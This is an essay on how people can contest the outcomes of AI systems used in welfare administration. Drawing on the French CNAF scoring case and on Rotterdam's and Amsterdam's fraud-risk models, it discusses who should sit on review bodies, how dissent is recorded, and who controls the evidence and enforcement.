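# Contesting the outcomes of AI systems: who reviews them, who controls the evidence, how dissent is recorded and who can stop a system

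## What it means to contest an AI outcome

Government agencies and companies use AI systems to decide who keeps a benefit, which job applicants reach an interview and which posts stay online. Contestation is a demand that those responsible for such a system justify, change or end an outcome, the system itself or its use. Contestability is the degree to which people can in practice challenge and change a decision or a system. A person can contest a great deal and still achieve nothing if nobody has the duty or the power to change what the system does.

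In October 2024 fifteen French organisations challenged the national family benefits agency, the CNAF, before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, over its use of suspicion scores to choose which recipients to check. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the algorithm processes the data of more than 32 million people every month and calculates more than 13 million scores, and a low income, unemployment or a disability benefit raises a person's score. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is itself a claimant, so this is one side's description. By January 2026 the coalition had grown to 25 organisations, all asking for a ban, and expected a hearing that spring. The CNAF had by then published the source code of its current model, after earlier refusing to disclose the code in use. It also points to its ethics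 committee, which includes user associations, experts in law and technology, and its own representatives.

### Three targets

Suppose the agency checks a recipient and then stops her payments. She can challenge that single decision by arguing that her file contained an error or that the caseworker misread it. If she wins, she gets her money, but the scoring does not change.

A challenge to the system is a claim about a pattern. In their court brief, La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination, which no individual file could establish. Challengers also have to specify which system they mean, because systems change. The CNAF replaced its 2018 model with a 2025 model in January 2026, while the case was running. On 28 January, La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked the agency for the 2018 model, which was in use on the date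 of the disputed decision. The agency had not replied by the time La Quadrature du Net filed its next observations with the court.

People can also contest the decision to use an AI system. The French claimants want the court to annul the agency's implicit refusal, dated 16 September 2024, to stop scoring recipients. A more accurate model would not meet that demand. The obvious alternative is to pick people at random, which the agency's own ethics committee has discussed. Minutes from November 2025, published by CNAF (2025), note that a debate on random checks will be hard to avoid because the Council of Europe has called since 2017 for an end to targeting models of this kind. The contestability principle in Australia's proposed AI ethics framework also covered the decision to use a system, calling for an efficient process to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising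 Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined that principle through 65 public submissions.

It matters which target a challenger picks, because a win on one may leave the others unchanged. In a British case that involved data matching rather than a learned model, the tax authority wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because travel or residence data falsely suggested that they had emigrated. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the authority had too few experienced staff and had dropped a check against payroll records, as Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reported. Even if every family had appealed and won, the faulty match would still have been running. Conversely, Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*,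 point out that a model may perform equally well across demographic groups and still discriminate against a particular person, so evidence of equal performance does not resolve that person's complaint.

### Recourse and justification are different things

Much of the technical work on helping people who receive an unfavorable decision is about recourse, meaning advice on what they could change to get a better one next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have brought an interview. The advice may be useful, but it treats the present decision as correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), which also defines formal levels of contestability, uses a refused loan to illustrate the difference between recourse and contestation. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have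 repaid and asks how to become someone who would, while one who contests the refusal says that she would have repaid all along.

Recourse and contestation call for different information. Recourse is only helpful if it names things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. A challenge often relies on things the person cannot change, such as race or age, because a decision based on them may be unlawful. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes the person and the institution will cooperate, while contestation is adversarial, since an institution may lose trust or face liability if someone finds its mistake. An agency that offers only recourse will end up telling people it has wronged to change their own circumstances, without giving them a way to challenge the decision.

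In general justification, the third kind, experts show that a system is reliable and fair enough to use on a whole population by testing it on data it has not seen, auditing it and monitoring it after launch. Ordinary people can't do this work themselves, but they are entitled to know that someone competent has done it. The evidence is a track record, which can be good even if the system gets some individual cases wrong. A model that is right 95 times in 100 is wrong about five people, and none of the 100 can tell from the average whether they are among the five.

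Who has to prove what is more disputed. Huang and Grote argue that developers and authorities must show that a model is reliable, but that the person contesting a decision must detect the error in it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), a study by German legal and social researchers, instead puts the burden on the operator, who must demonstrate that the decision was fair and followed the relevant norms. The disagreement is partly resolved if we distinguish, as Huang and Grote do, between evidence strong enough to trigger a review and evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. It seems reasonable to ask a layperson to show a serious possibility of error to get a review. Asking her for enough evidence to overturn the decision, when the agency holds the data and the model, would defeat most valid complaints.

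Huang and Grote also want to reserve the word "contestability" for individual decisions, and to treat doubts about the system or its use as matters of justification. Their reason is that a person fighting one decision needs different information from a public judging a whole deployment. They are right about this, which is why the three targets need separating. But the narrow definition fits the French case badly. The claimants there are making an adversarial demand about the system and its use before a court that can rule on it, rather than waiting for experts to reassure them, and "contestation" is the natural word for that. Lyons and colleagues likewise treat contestability as broader than recourse or the correction of faulty data, because it requires channels for people to bring challenges and procedures for reviewing them.

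### What counts as an answer

A channel for contesting an outcome is worth little unless someone has to respond. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from giving out information voluntarily, though some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough.

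His idea of a consequence is fairly loose. Many ombudsmen obtain redress even though they cannot punish anyone, and sometimes one body investigates while another applies the pressure. Something similar is happening in France. The Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman, left the ruling to the court, the Conseil d'État, but sent it an opinion in October 2025 that, by the coalition's account, confirmed the algorithm's discriminatory effect.

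A complaint box is an online form on which anyone can report a problem with an AI system, but the operator has no duty to reply. Information flows from the complainant to the operator, whereas Bovens's account needs it to flow the other way. The operator need not explain anything, the complainant cannot ask a follow-up question, nobody passes judgement, and the operator faces no consequences for ignoring the form. Lyons and colleagues describe similar problems in a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation. Of these, 230 had appealed, and many ran into trouble. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and users complained that their requests got no response or resolution.

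Some operators surely do read complaints and fix their systems because of them. Bovens would call this responsiveness, and he has nothing against it, but the operator remains free to stop. He also distinguishes transparency and consultation from accountability. Publishing source code, as the CNAF did, gives a forum material to work with but does not create a forum. An ethics committee that includes user associations may improve a policy before anyone adopts it, but it can hold the agency to account only if the agency must answer its questions and stands to lose something by ignoring its view.

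### Parties and stages

Bovens's two roles are too few for an AI system, because the organisation that built it is often not the one that uses it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, drew a fuller cast from a systematic review of research published between 2016 and 2021. Their framework has four kinds of party, and matches each with features that a contestable system should offer:

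- Developers build in safeguards that limit what the system can do by itself, for instance a second, independent system that checks its decisions and flags disagreements for human review.
- Human controllers, the people who work with the system's output, have controls for correcting or overriding it.
- Decision subjects, the people about whom the system decides, can use some of those controls, and they get explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools for scrutinising the system as a whole.
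- Third parties, such as civil society groups or government agencies, can use the scrutiny tools and request intervention on behalf of individuals or groups.

The framework also sets out six practices: assessing likely harms before development starts, involving critics in the design, testing the system before launch, testing it again afterward, training users and arranging outside oversight. Alfrink and colleagues insist on dialogue throughout. They argue that human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer lacks the authority to change the result or has only the information the system supplied, and that an appeal should be more than a way for people to complain. They acknowledge that their sample of papers was small, that many of those papers proposed untested measures, and that the framework itself had not yet been validated. They do expect it to suit local government, where they do much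 of their research.

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. An affected person is anyone who is subject to the system's decisions or bears the consequences of its use, including the children of a parent who loses a benefit. Alfrink and colleagues' "human controllers" are usually the deployer's staff, and their powers vary widely. For example, a caseworker may be able to disregard a score but have no say over whether the office keeps buying scores.

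Contesting an outcome also happens in stages. Lyons and colleagues' sequence starts with the decision, followed by notice of the decision and of the right to contest it, an explanation, a mechanism for lodging the challenge and finally a review. Bovens's account also requires a judgement and then enforcement, when somebody makes sure that the deployer pays the money back, corrects the record or changes the system. A failure at an early stage can make the later ones irrelevant; for example, people who never learn that a model picked them will not ask for an explanation.

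### An invented city

An imaginary city can illustrate these distinctions. It pays benefits to 20,000 people and re-examines 2,000 of them each year to see whether they still qualify. A model built by a private vendor, the provider, chooses the 2,000. The city is the deployer, and its caseworkers do the re-examinations and decide whether payments continue. One recipient says the model wrongly picked her because the city's records still showed a former partner living at her address. She also says her caseworker then wrongly cut her off for failing to send bank statements, when she had sent them on time.

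The invented city resembles Rotterdam, which investigates some of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients every year. From 2017 it used a machine learning model built with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, to give each recipient a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred those at the top for investigation. The model was trained on earlier investigations, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*. Rotterdam paused it in 2021, after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The practice is spreading in the United States, where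 states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI to flag possible problems in food assistance cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026).

In the invented city, the recipient can contest two single decisions, and they need different arguments. Under the benefit rules, whether the caseworker was right to cut her off depends on whether the statements arrived in time. To contest her selection by the model, she has to point to something specific, such as the outdated address if it raised her score. Her innocence does not by itself show that the model erred, because any method that picks 2,000 people will pick some who have done nothing wrong. She also needs to know how the caseworker used the model's output, and Huang and Grote set aside cases in which a human makes the final decision for this reason. According to the CNAF committee's minutes,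 a court may treat a decision as automated even though a person took part, if a score in practice determines the result.

Suppose she wins on both counts, and the city restores her payments and corrects her address. The other 1,999 people on that year's list would still be on it. If outdated addresses had put many of them there, she could complain about the system, but she would need other people's records to do so. She might instead object to scoring benefit recipients at all, however accurate the scores are, and ask the city to draw the 2,000 names at random. That would end the scoring and give her, like every other recipient in the invented city, a one in ten chance of re-examination each year.

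## Who sits on the review body

The recipient in the invented city could raise three complaints, and no single reviewer could judge all of them well. A benefits lawyer can say whether the caseworker had grounds to stop her payments. Somebody has to run the model to find out whether an old address raised her score. Lawyers and programmers have no special standing to judge whether the city should score benefit recipients at all. A review body therefore needs several kinds of people. The six obvious candidates are an independent critic, a domain expert, an affected person or an advocate, a technical tester, a representative of the deployer, and a chair. Two Dutch cities have tried different combinations of these roles for welfare algorithms.

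### Five experts judge Rotterdam's model

In 2023 Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias and convenes ethics panels, set up a commission to judge the model Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. Its five members were a researcher at the Rotterdam ombudsman's office, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, two academics who study technology and its governance, and a Tilburg alderman whose portfolio included digital policy. They met once, on 30 June, and all five approved the final text two months later. Rotterdam had not commissioned the work. The foundation offered the members a fee, and is itself funded by public and philanthropic grants, including money from the Dutch interior ministry.

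Before the meeting, the foundation's researchers spoke to people whom the algorithm had scored, their advocates, journalists and the city. They summarized the results in a problem statement, which the commission used as the basis for its discussion. But none of the commission's five members is listed as a benefit recipient. The foundation describes the commission as representing the relevant interests, which is true only if ombudsmen can stand in for the people who complain to them. Ombudsmen hear a great many complaints, but they don't lose their own rent money if a re-examination goes badly.

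El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, accepted that a city may use an algorithm to choose whom to re-examine, under strict conditions. Much depended on the purpose of the re-examination, and the commission would allow a city to use more personal characteristics if it wanted to help people correct mistakes in their paperwork. A Dutch re-examination is formally separate from a fraud investigation, but welfare recipients can easily experience it as an accusation, so the commission assumed a strict check when it reviewed the variables.

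The commission approved six of the 17 variables it considered: age, missed appointments, reminders to send in information, participation in a back-to-work programme, type of household, and the rule that adjusts benefits for people who share living costs. It rejected the other eleven: postcode, gender, low literacy, ADHD, visits to a psychologist, number of children, sector of work experience, assertiveness, professional appearance, the reason for an appointment, and the means of contact (such as phone or email). Postcode and low literacy can act as proxies for ethnic origin. A caseworker's impression of someone's assertiveness is subjective, and the commission did not want one clash with an official to count against a person forever. Missed appointments, by contrast, have some connection with whether a recipient is cooperating. The commission offered the list as a suggestion and told cities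 to weigh each variable in their own setting. Low literacy, for example, might be a good way to find people who need help with forms.

The commission also ruled out the type of model Rotterdam had used, xgboost, a machine learning method that combines hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. To explain a selection, the city would have to tell a recipient that some fraction of the trees had picked her for her age and another fraction for her living situation. The commission thought this would make it practically impossible for her to object. It wanted letters to name the criteria, such as being between two given ages and having a housemate, and advised cities to use simpler models that make this possible. It also told them to mix their methods and keep using random samples, so that investigators would not return to the same group year after year because of one profile.

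Nobody had to follow the commission's advice, since Algorithm Audit has no legal mandate and Rotterdam had stopped using the model two years earlier. According to Leiden University's *Algoprudence*, the commission addressed its advice to all Dutch and European municipalities, and Algorithm Audit presented it to the Dutch digitalisation minister in November 2023.

"Algoprudence" is a play on jurisprudence. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, use it to mean case-by-case judgements on the responsible use of algorithms that panels outside the courts publish with their reasons. They argue that an official cannot tell from general legal principles, such as the duty to give reasons, whether the number of children is an acceptable variable. Courts see too few cases to settle such questions, and legislators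 cannot write rules that detailed. A city considering a similar model could instead read the Rotterdam advice and adapt it.

This is a sensible idea, but all three authors hold positions at Algorithm Audit, and they acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence that other cities already use the advice. They also leave open who may act as the judging body. This is a large gap because a non-binding opinion has only its reasons and the standing of the people who signed it, while people obey a court's ruling even if they think little of the judge.

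### Rotterdam's own advisory board

Rotterdam also has a standing panel, the Algorithm Advisory Board, which began work in August 2022. The consultants Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff had outlined it a year earlier in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam* (2021). They proposed a group of outside experts who would check once or twice a year whether officials had followed the rules for high-risk algorithms, and who would decide for themselves what to examine and how.

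The city set up a weaker board. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024), the board's first annual report, stresses that it gives advice and has no supervisory function. Its five members were all academics, with backgrounds ranging from public administration and law to engineering and philosophy. By the end of 2023 they had held four regular meetings and made 42 recommendations. The city declined one, which asked officials to think early on about how an algorithm could advance public values, because it considered this a political choice.

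One refusal in 42 may mean that the city is receptive to the board's advice, or that the board asks for things that are easy to grant. Several recommendations concern flow charts and record-keeping, but others were more fundamental. When the welfare department asked in April 2023 for advice on checking for bias, the board told it to examine its assumptions that fraud was a serious danger and that AI could help reduce it.

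At the same meeting, the board could not answer the department's question about synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) because no member knew enough about it. It skipped the legal questions because its lawyer, who later left, was ill. In a self-assessment that November, the members wrote that they could not gather information themselves and depended on what the city gave them. They named "ethics-washing", the use of an ethics panel to make a project look more careful than it is, as a concrete threat. The board also had no benefit recipient among its members, though it twice urged the city to involve residents more, first in the design of algorithms and later in its policy on sensors in public places.

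### Amsterdam gives recipients a seat

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a different kind of body, advised the city on welfare policy and had up to 15 members. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) reserved at least a third of the seats for clients of the welfare and sheltered employment services who spoke for themselves, and the rest mainly for organisations that defended clients' interests. In autumn 2021, city staff brought the council a plan for Smart Check, a model that would score new benefit applications and flag those most likely to contain serious errors.

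Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a welfare model that a team had worked on carefully since 2019. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as assets and earlier applications. They chose a method that scores each input separately and adds the scores, so that staff could see what each one contributed. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

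After three meetings, the Participation Council told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists two further objections: that using variables such as year of birth was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The team then dropped age and some other variables, and continued.

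In its first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team reweighted the training cases until the error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants matched, and in spring 2023 it began a pilot on almost 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved a closer look. According to the more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The responsible alderman ended the project in November 2023.

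The city's decision to stop came twenty months after the Participation Council's letter and followed a failed pilot. An outside adviser, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, had also told the city to stop, so the council should not be given credit for the decision. The council did get the list of inputs shortened, and it made an early written objection that turned out to be well founded. Applicants still did not have a fair system after the halt, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, told the reporters that the council had always called the old system discriminatory.

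The Rotterdam and Amsterdam panels disagreed about the use of age. The Rotterdam commission, which had no recipient among its members, put age on its list of acceptable variables. It reasoned that authorities often have good grounds to distinguish by age, and that cities already exempt people above pension age from re-examination. The Amsterdam council, which included recipients, had called the use of age discriminatory more than a year earlier. The two panels looked at different models, so this does not prove that a recipient's vote would have changed the Rotterdam list, but it suggests that the list depended partly on who sat on the commission.

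### The six seats

An independent critic is the member who can most easily say that a project should not exist. De Zwart came close to this role in Amsterdam. He warned that equal error rates across nationalities could still hide worse treatment of migrant women, for example, and he doubted that a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its residents will do next. Ordinary contact tends to weaken a critic's independence, and so does money. Members of Rotterdam's board worried about conflicts of interest because their research also involved them with the city. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search engine audits, warns that a market for expert audits may reward auditors who do not challenge the status quo. The critic should have a vote, because a deployer can ignore an adviser's objections.

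A domain expert knows the system's field, in this case benefit law and the daily practice of a welfare office. Many such experts have spent their careers in the agency or on contracts with it, and may no longer notice what an outsider would find odd. The Rotterdam commission avoided this problem by including the Tilburg alderman, who knew how a city makes digital policy but had no part in Rotterdam's model. He still had some interest in a lenient answer, because the advice also applied to Tilburg. Experts from outside the deployer can vote, while its own specialists should appear as witnesses.

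People affected by a system know what happens after it scores them. In Kersing (2026), a thesis on Dutch welfare, Ceylan calls benefits a trap that leaves people more damaged than before. Ceylan also wants recipients to see everything the city holds on them, including the notes in their files. Such notes matter to a review. The Rotterdam commission excluded them as model inputs because a model that registers only whether a note exists loses its meaning. An advocate has less direct experience but has seen many files, and can recognise a pattern that one recipient would take for bad luck.

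The recipient and the advocate are both open to pressure. The recipient's income depends on the agency she is judging, and the advocate's organisation may depend on it for subsidies. They should still vote on the system and its use, because they bear the consequences of a mistake. The recipient should step aside when the review body considers her own file, and the advocate should do so when it considers a client's.

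The technical tester can check claims that everyone else has to take on trust. Amsterdam's analysts, for example, compared the model's errors with the caseworkers' and found that the two were biased in opposite directions. But a tester who needs the deployer's data has a reason to stay on good terms with the deployer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of how AI components work together, found that the system's developers took part in 46.6% of the audits, especially where auditors needed access to the data or the model. Payment is another risk. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay for their own independent audits, which led AlgorithmWatch to ask, in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, who will audit the auditors.

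The tester should appear before the panel as a witness, without a vote. Rotterdam's board got stuck on a technical question that a witness could have answered. A tester can measure how many people from each group the model wrongly flags, but the whole panel should decide how many is too many. Members may also find it harder to press the tester on weak results if the tester is a colleague with a vote.

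The deployer's representative knows how staff really use the scores and what the organisation would lose without them. Every panel needs this information, but the representative can also capture the panel by choosing which documents the other members see and when. Rotterdam's board partly addresses this by reserving a closed part of each meeting for the members to talk among themselves, and city managers deliberately limit their role in the substance. The deployer and the provider should each give evidence, answer questions and then leave the room.

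The last member is the chair, who knows the procedure and should notice when the panel is about to decide without hearing from somebody who matters. A chair controls the agenda and often the wording of the result. In Rotterdam, for example, the chair writes up the board's advice after each meeting. It therefore matters a great deal who appoints the chair. The safest arrangement is a non-voting chair chosen by someone other than the deployer.

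In the invented city, the review body could have seven voting members: two recipients and one advocate, two domain experts from outside the city, and two independent critics. No group would have a majority. The vendor, the city's welfare department and a tester would appear as witnesses.

### Selection, pay and removal

Drawing names by lot may protect a review body from capture, since nobody chooses the members, but a small panel can leave out the people the system affects. Citizen panels go back to the jury system, and openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes European panels that work in small groups of around twelve. Suppose the invented city has 400,000 residents, so its 20,000 benefit recipients make up 5% of the population. A panel of twelve would then have a 54% chance (0.95^12) of judging the welfare model without any recipients, and a 34% chance of including exactly one.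 The city would have to draw 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one recipient.

Reserving seats for recipients and drawing lots among those willing to serve stops the deployer from choosing who represents them, but the draw will often miss small groups. If 5% of recipients are refugees, for example, a draw for five seats will include no refugees 77% of the time. A panel can't have a seat for every group, so it also needs the power to call witnesses from groups the draw missed.

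The Dutch cities did not choose members by lot. The table compares the two Rotterdam panels with Amsterdam's Participation Council and its successor, established by Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

| Body | Members | Who appoints | Pay | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam commission (2023) | 5: two from ombudsman offices, two academics, one alderman | Algorithm Audit | Fee offered | One case |
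| Rotterdam advisory board (from 2022) | 5 academics | The city | €372.60 a meeting in 2023, chair €558.90 | Four years, renewable once, in the 2021 plan |
| Amsterdam Participation Council (2016–2024) | Up to 15, at least a third of seats for clients | City executive, on the council's nomination | Capped expenses | Three years, renewable once |
| Amsterdam advisory council (from 2025) | 6 to 12, clients and client organisations | City executive | Capped expenses | Three years, renewable once |

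The professors received a fee, while the benefit recipients were reimbursed for expenses. Gemeente Rotterdam justifies the fee by saying that the professors' expertise is scarce, but first-hand knowledge of a re-examination is also scarce on these panels. Equal pay is not simple to arrange because benefit rules limit what recipients may accept, as El Aazani and colleagues note in another context. A city that wants recipients on its panels would have to exempt the fee from those rules or find another way to pay them.

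Conflicts of interest call for two rules. One should bar some people from membership altogether. Amsterdam, for example, excludes city councillors and anyone who helps carry out the benefit laws for the city. The other should cover members who have only occasional conflicts. In Rotterdam, board members must report such a conflict and withdraw from the discussion. American research ethics boards, which approve studies on human subjects, also exclude members with a conflict from the review, but usefully let them supply information if the board asks for it.

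A deployer can do the most harm by removing reviewers. Under the 2015 ordinance, the process for removing a member of Amsterdam's Participation Council began when the council itself lost confidence in that person. The city also had to ensure that serving on the council did not disadvantage clients in their dealings with the welfare service. In January 2024 the city abolished the council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

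The city has more control over the new council than it had over the old one. The executive can now withdraw an appointment for poor functioning or "other weighty reasons" without a request from the council. It also appoints the chair, who has no vote. The clause against retaliation has been removed, so members who criticise the welfare office have less protection from it than before. Former members of the old council may not join the new one. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes the members who opposed Smart Check. City staff write the council's advice according to the council's wishes, because the city wanted to spare volunteers the paperwork. Since October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) has also allowed the city to appoint former clients and experts, with a target of at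 least six clients or representatives of client organisations.

### Does a seat change anything?

Supporters of participation say that affected people notice things that experts miss, and there is decent evidence for this in consumer technology. *WeAudit* (2025) cites several studies in which ordinary users found harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors had failed to detect, and *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with teachers in Hawai‘i, draws on similar findings. The evidence for organised panels is thinner. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people at a conference, all with technical backgrounds, looked for harms to queer communities in four invented AI systems. The organisers did not run a conventional audit for comparison, so they could not show that their method found anything such an audit would have missed. They acknowledge this and call the work a proof of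 concept.

The Amsterdam case suggests a division of labour. The Participation Council questioned whether a 3% fraud rate justified the scheme, and analysts found the bias by nationality. Journalists later found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had not tested for this, though a parent on benefits might well have asked it to.

A second argument is that participation makes a decision legitimate. This is probably true in the long run, but officials who expect participation to produce consent may be disappointed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a study of benefit recipients found that even a right of appeal raised their trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever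 have supported the project. He may be right, but if the people concerned still object after three meetings and a detailed presentation, their objection is evidence about the project as well as about the council.

Critics reply that participation mostly makes decisions that officials have already made look legitimate. They often use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which ranks schemes by how much power they give the public. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI consultations on the middle rungs, where people may comment but decide nothing, and *The Right to AI* (2025) calls the practice "participation-washing". The best documented example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a model scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority, but *Govern, Map, Measure,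 Absorb* (2026) found that "community" in the official documents meant organisations that provide services, while the families appeared only as data subjects. The county had decided to score families before participation began, so the process had no place for objections to scoring itself.

Amsterdam was more open than this, but the timing was similar. The Participation Council first heard of Smart Check about two years into its development, and the elected city councillors heard of it only in the month the pilot was due to start. The city's platform, openresearch.amsterdam, accurately reports the Participation Council's call to stop and have no algorithm, but then concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm.

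Surveys suggest that most affected people don't get even a token seat. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of people who work on AI systems, found that 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public in its development. For people who are affected without using the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. Typical end users were involved much more often, at 58%, but in a welfare office the end users are the caseworkers, not the people claiming benefits.

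These figures concern development, and the evidence on audits is less complete. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or close to the auditing field, and recommended that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. The Eticas Foundation, which argues for community-led audits, observes that most proposals for external audits give a role only to auditors and developers.

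Lay members may defer to the experts, but the Amsterdam council held out against a project that the privacy officials and Deloitte had approved. Recipients had the advantage of holding at least five of its 15 seats, sitting beside organisations with decades of experience, and meeting without the city. American research ethics boards, by contrast, need only one member from outside science and one from outside the institution, and the same person can fill both places. Disagreeing is much harder for the only lay person among specialists. Members who refuse to defer may not be taken seriously, as when de Koning put the council's resistance down to "too much emotion".

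Some reformers conclude that people given a seat also need authority. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes paid community bodies with power over what testers examine and how well a system must perform before anyone uses it, and would write these powers into contracts or law. But a panel of recipients and critics has no clear body to answer to, unlike an alderman, who answers to an elected council. *The Right to AI* also concedes that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as health care and criminal justice. A reasonable compromise would leave the final decision with the alderman but require a public reply, with reasons, to each recommendation before the system goes live.

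*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests keeping a ledger of what participants contributed, what influence it had and what they received for their work. For Smart Check, the ledger would have recorded that the city accepted the members' objection to the use of age, rejected their demand to stop and paid their expenses.

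## Mapping who controls the evidence and the appeal

Even well-chosen reviewers achieve little if other people control the evidence and can ignore the verdict. Amsterdam's Participation Council understood Smart Check well enough to object to it, but the city owned the model and made the decision. Rotterdam's advisory board depended on what officials chose to give it. A power map is a table showing which parties hold which evidence and who can open, decide and enforce a review. It makes such problems visible before a dispute begins.

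### Drawing the map

The first step is to list the parties along the supply chain, from whoever supplies the data to whoever lives with the result. For a welfare model, the list might include the office that keeps the address register, the vendor, the welfare department and its caseworkers, the recipients and their advocates, the review body and the courts. Suppliers are easy to forget, and in a long chain everyone can blame somebody else. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. When applicants sued it for discrimination, Workday replied that it only supplied a tool and that employers did the hiring. In 2024 a court let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

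Then ask eight questions about each party:

1. Does it know that the system made or influenced a decision?
2. Does it hold the data, the model and the logs (the system's records of what it did)?
3. Can it compel others to disclose what they hold?
4. Can it run its own tests on the system?
5. Can it open a review?
6. Does it decide the review?
7. Does it control the money that pays for the review?
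8. Can it enforce the result?

Each answer is "right", "favour" or "nothing". A party has a right if it can act, or get what it asks for, even when the others object. Possession counts as a right, since a vendor with the model on its own servers needs nobody's permission to inspect it. A favour lasts only as long as somebody else agrees. If a refusal would end the matter, the party has a favour, however friendly relations are now.

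The map records what each party could insist on, because voluntary cooperation tends to end when a dispute becomes serious. A city that willingly shows its advisers a model that works risks much more by showing them one that discriminates. This focus on formal rights may seem too suspicious, since Rotterdam followed nearly all of its board's advice without having to. A formal right is also of little use to someone who lacks the time or money to use it. The map does not predict how people will behave, and it has no column for publicity, which can make an institution act even when nobody has the power to command it.

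A map covers one target at a time, because the same person may be well placed to contest a decision about her but have almost no way to contest the system behind it.

### The invented city's map

Suppose the recipient in the invented city now complains about the system itself, because she suspects that outdated addresses put many people on the re-examination list. The city's letter told her about the re-examination but did not mention a model. The vendor keeps the model on its own servers and sends the welfare department a list of names and scores. The contract does not require the vendor to show anything more. The review body can examine the system only if the department refers the complaint, and even then it can only give advice. The department also sets the body's annual budget. A court could order disclosure and bind the city, but it will hear a claim about the system only from someone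 who can already point to signs of a pattern.

The data and the model are in different hands, so the table gives each its own row.

| Invented city: complaint about the system | Recipient and advocate | Vendor | Welfare department | Review body | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whom the model selected | Nothing | Right | Right | Favour | Nothing |
| Holds the address data | Nothing | Right | Right | Favour | Nothing |
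| Holds the model and logs | Nothing | Right | Favour | Favour | Nothing |
| Can compel disclosure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Right |
| Can run tests | Nothing | Right | Favour | Favour | Right |
| Can open a review | Favour | Nothing | Right | Nothing | Nothing |
| Decides the review | Nothing | Nothing | Right | Favour | Right |
| Controls the money | Nothing | Nothing | Right | Favour | Right |
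| Can enforce the result | Nothing | Nothing | Right | Nothing | Right |

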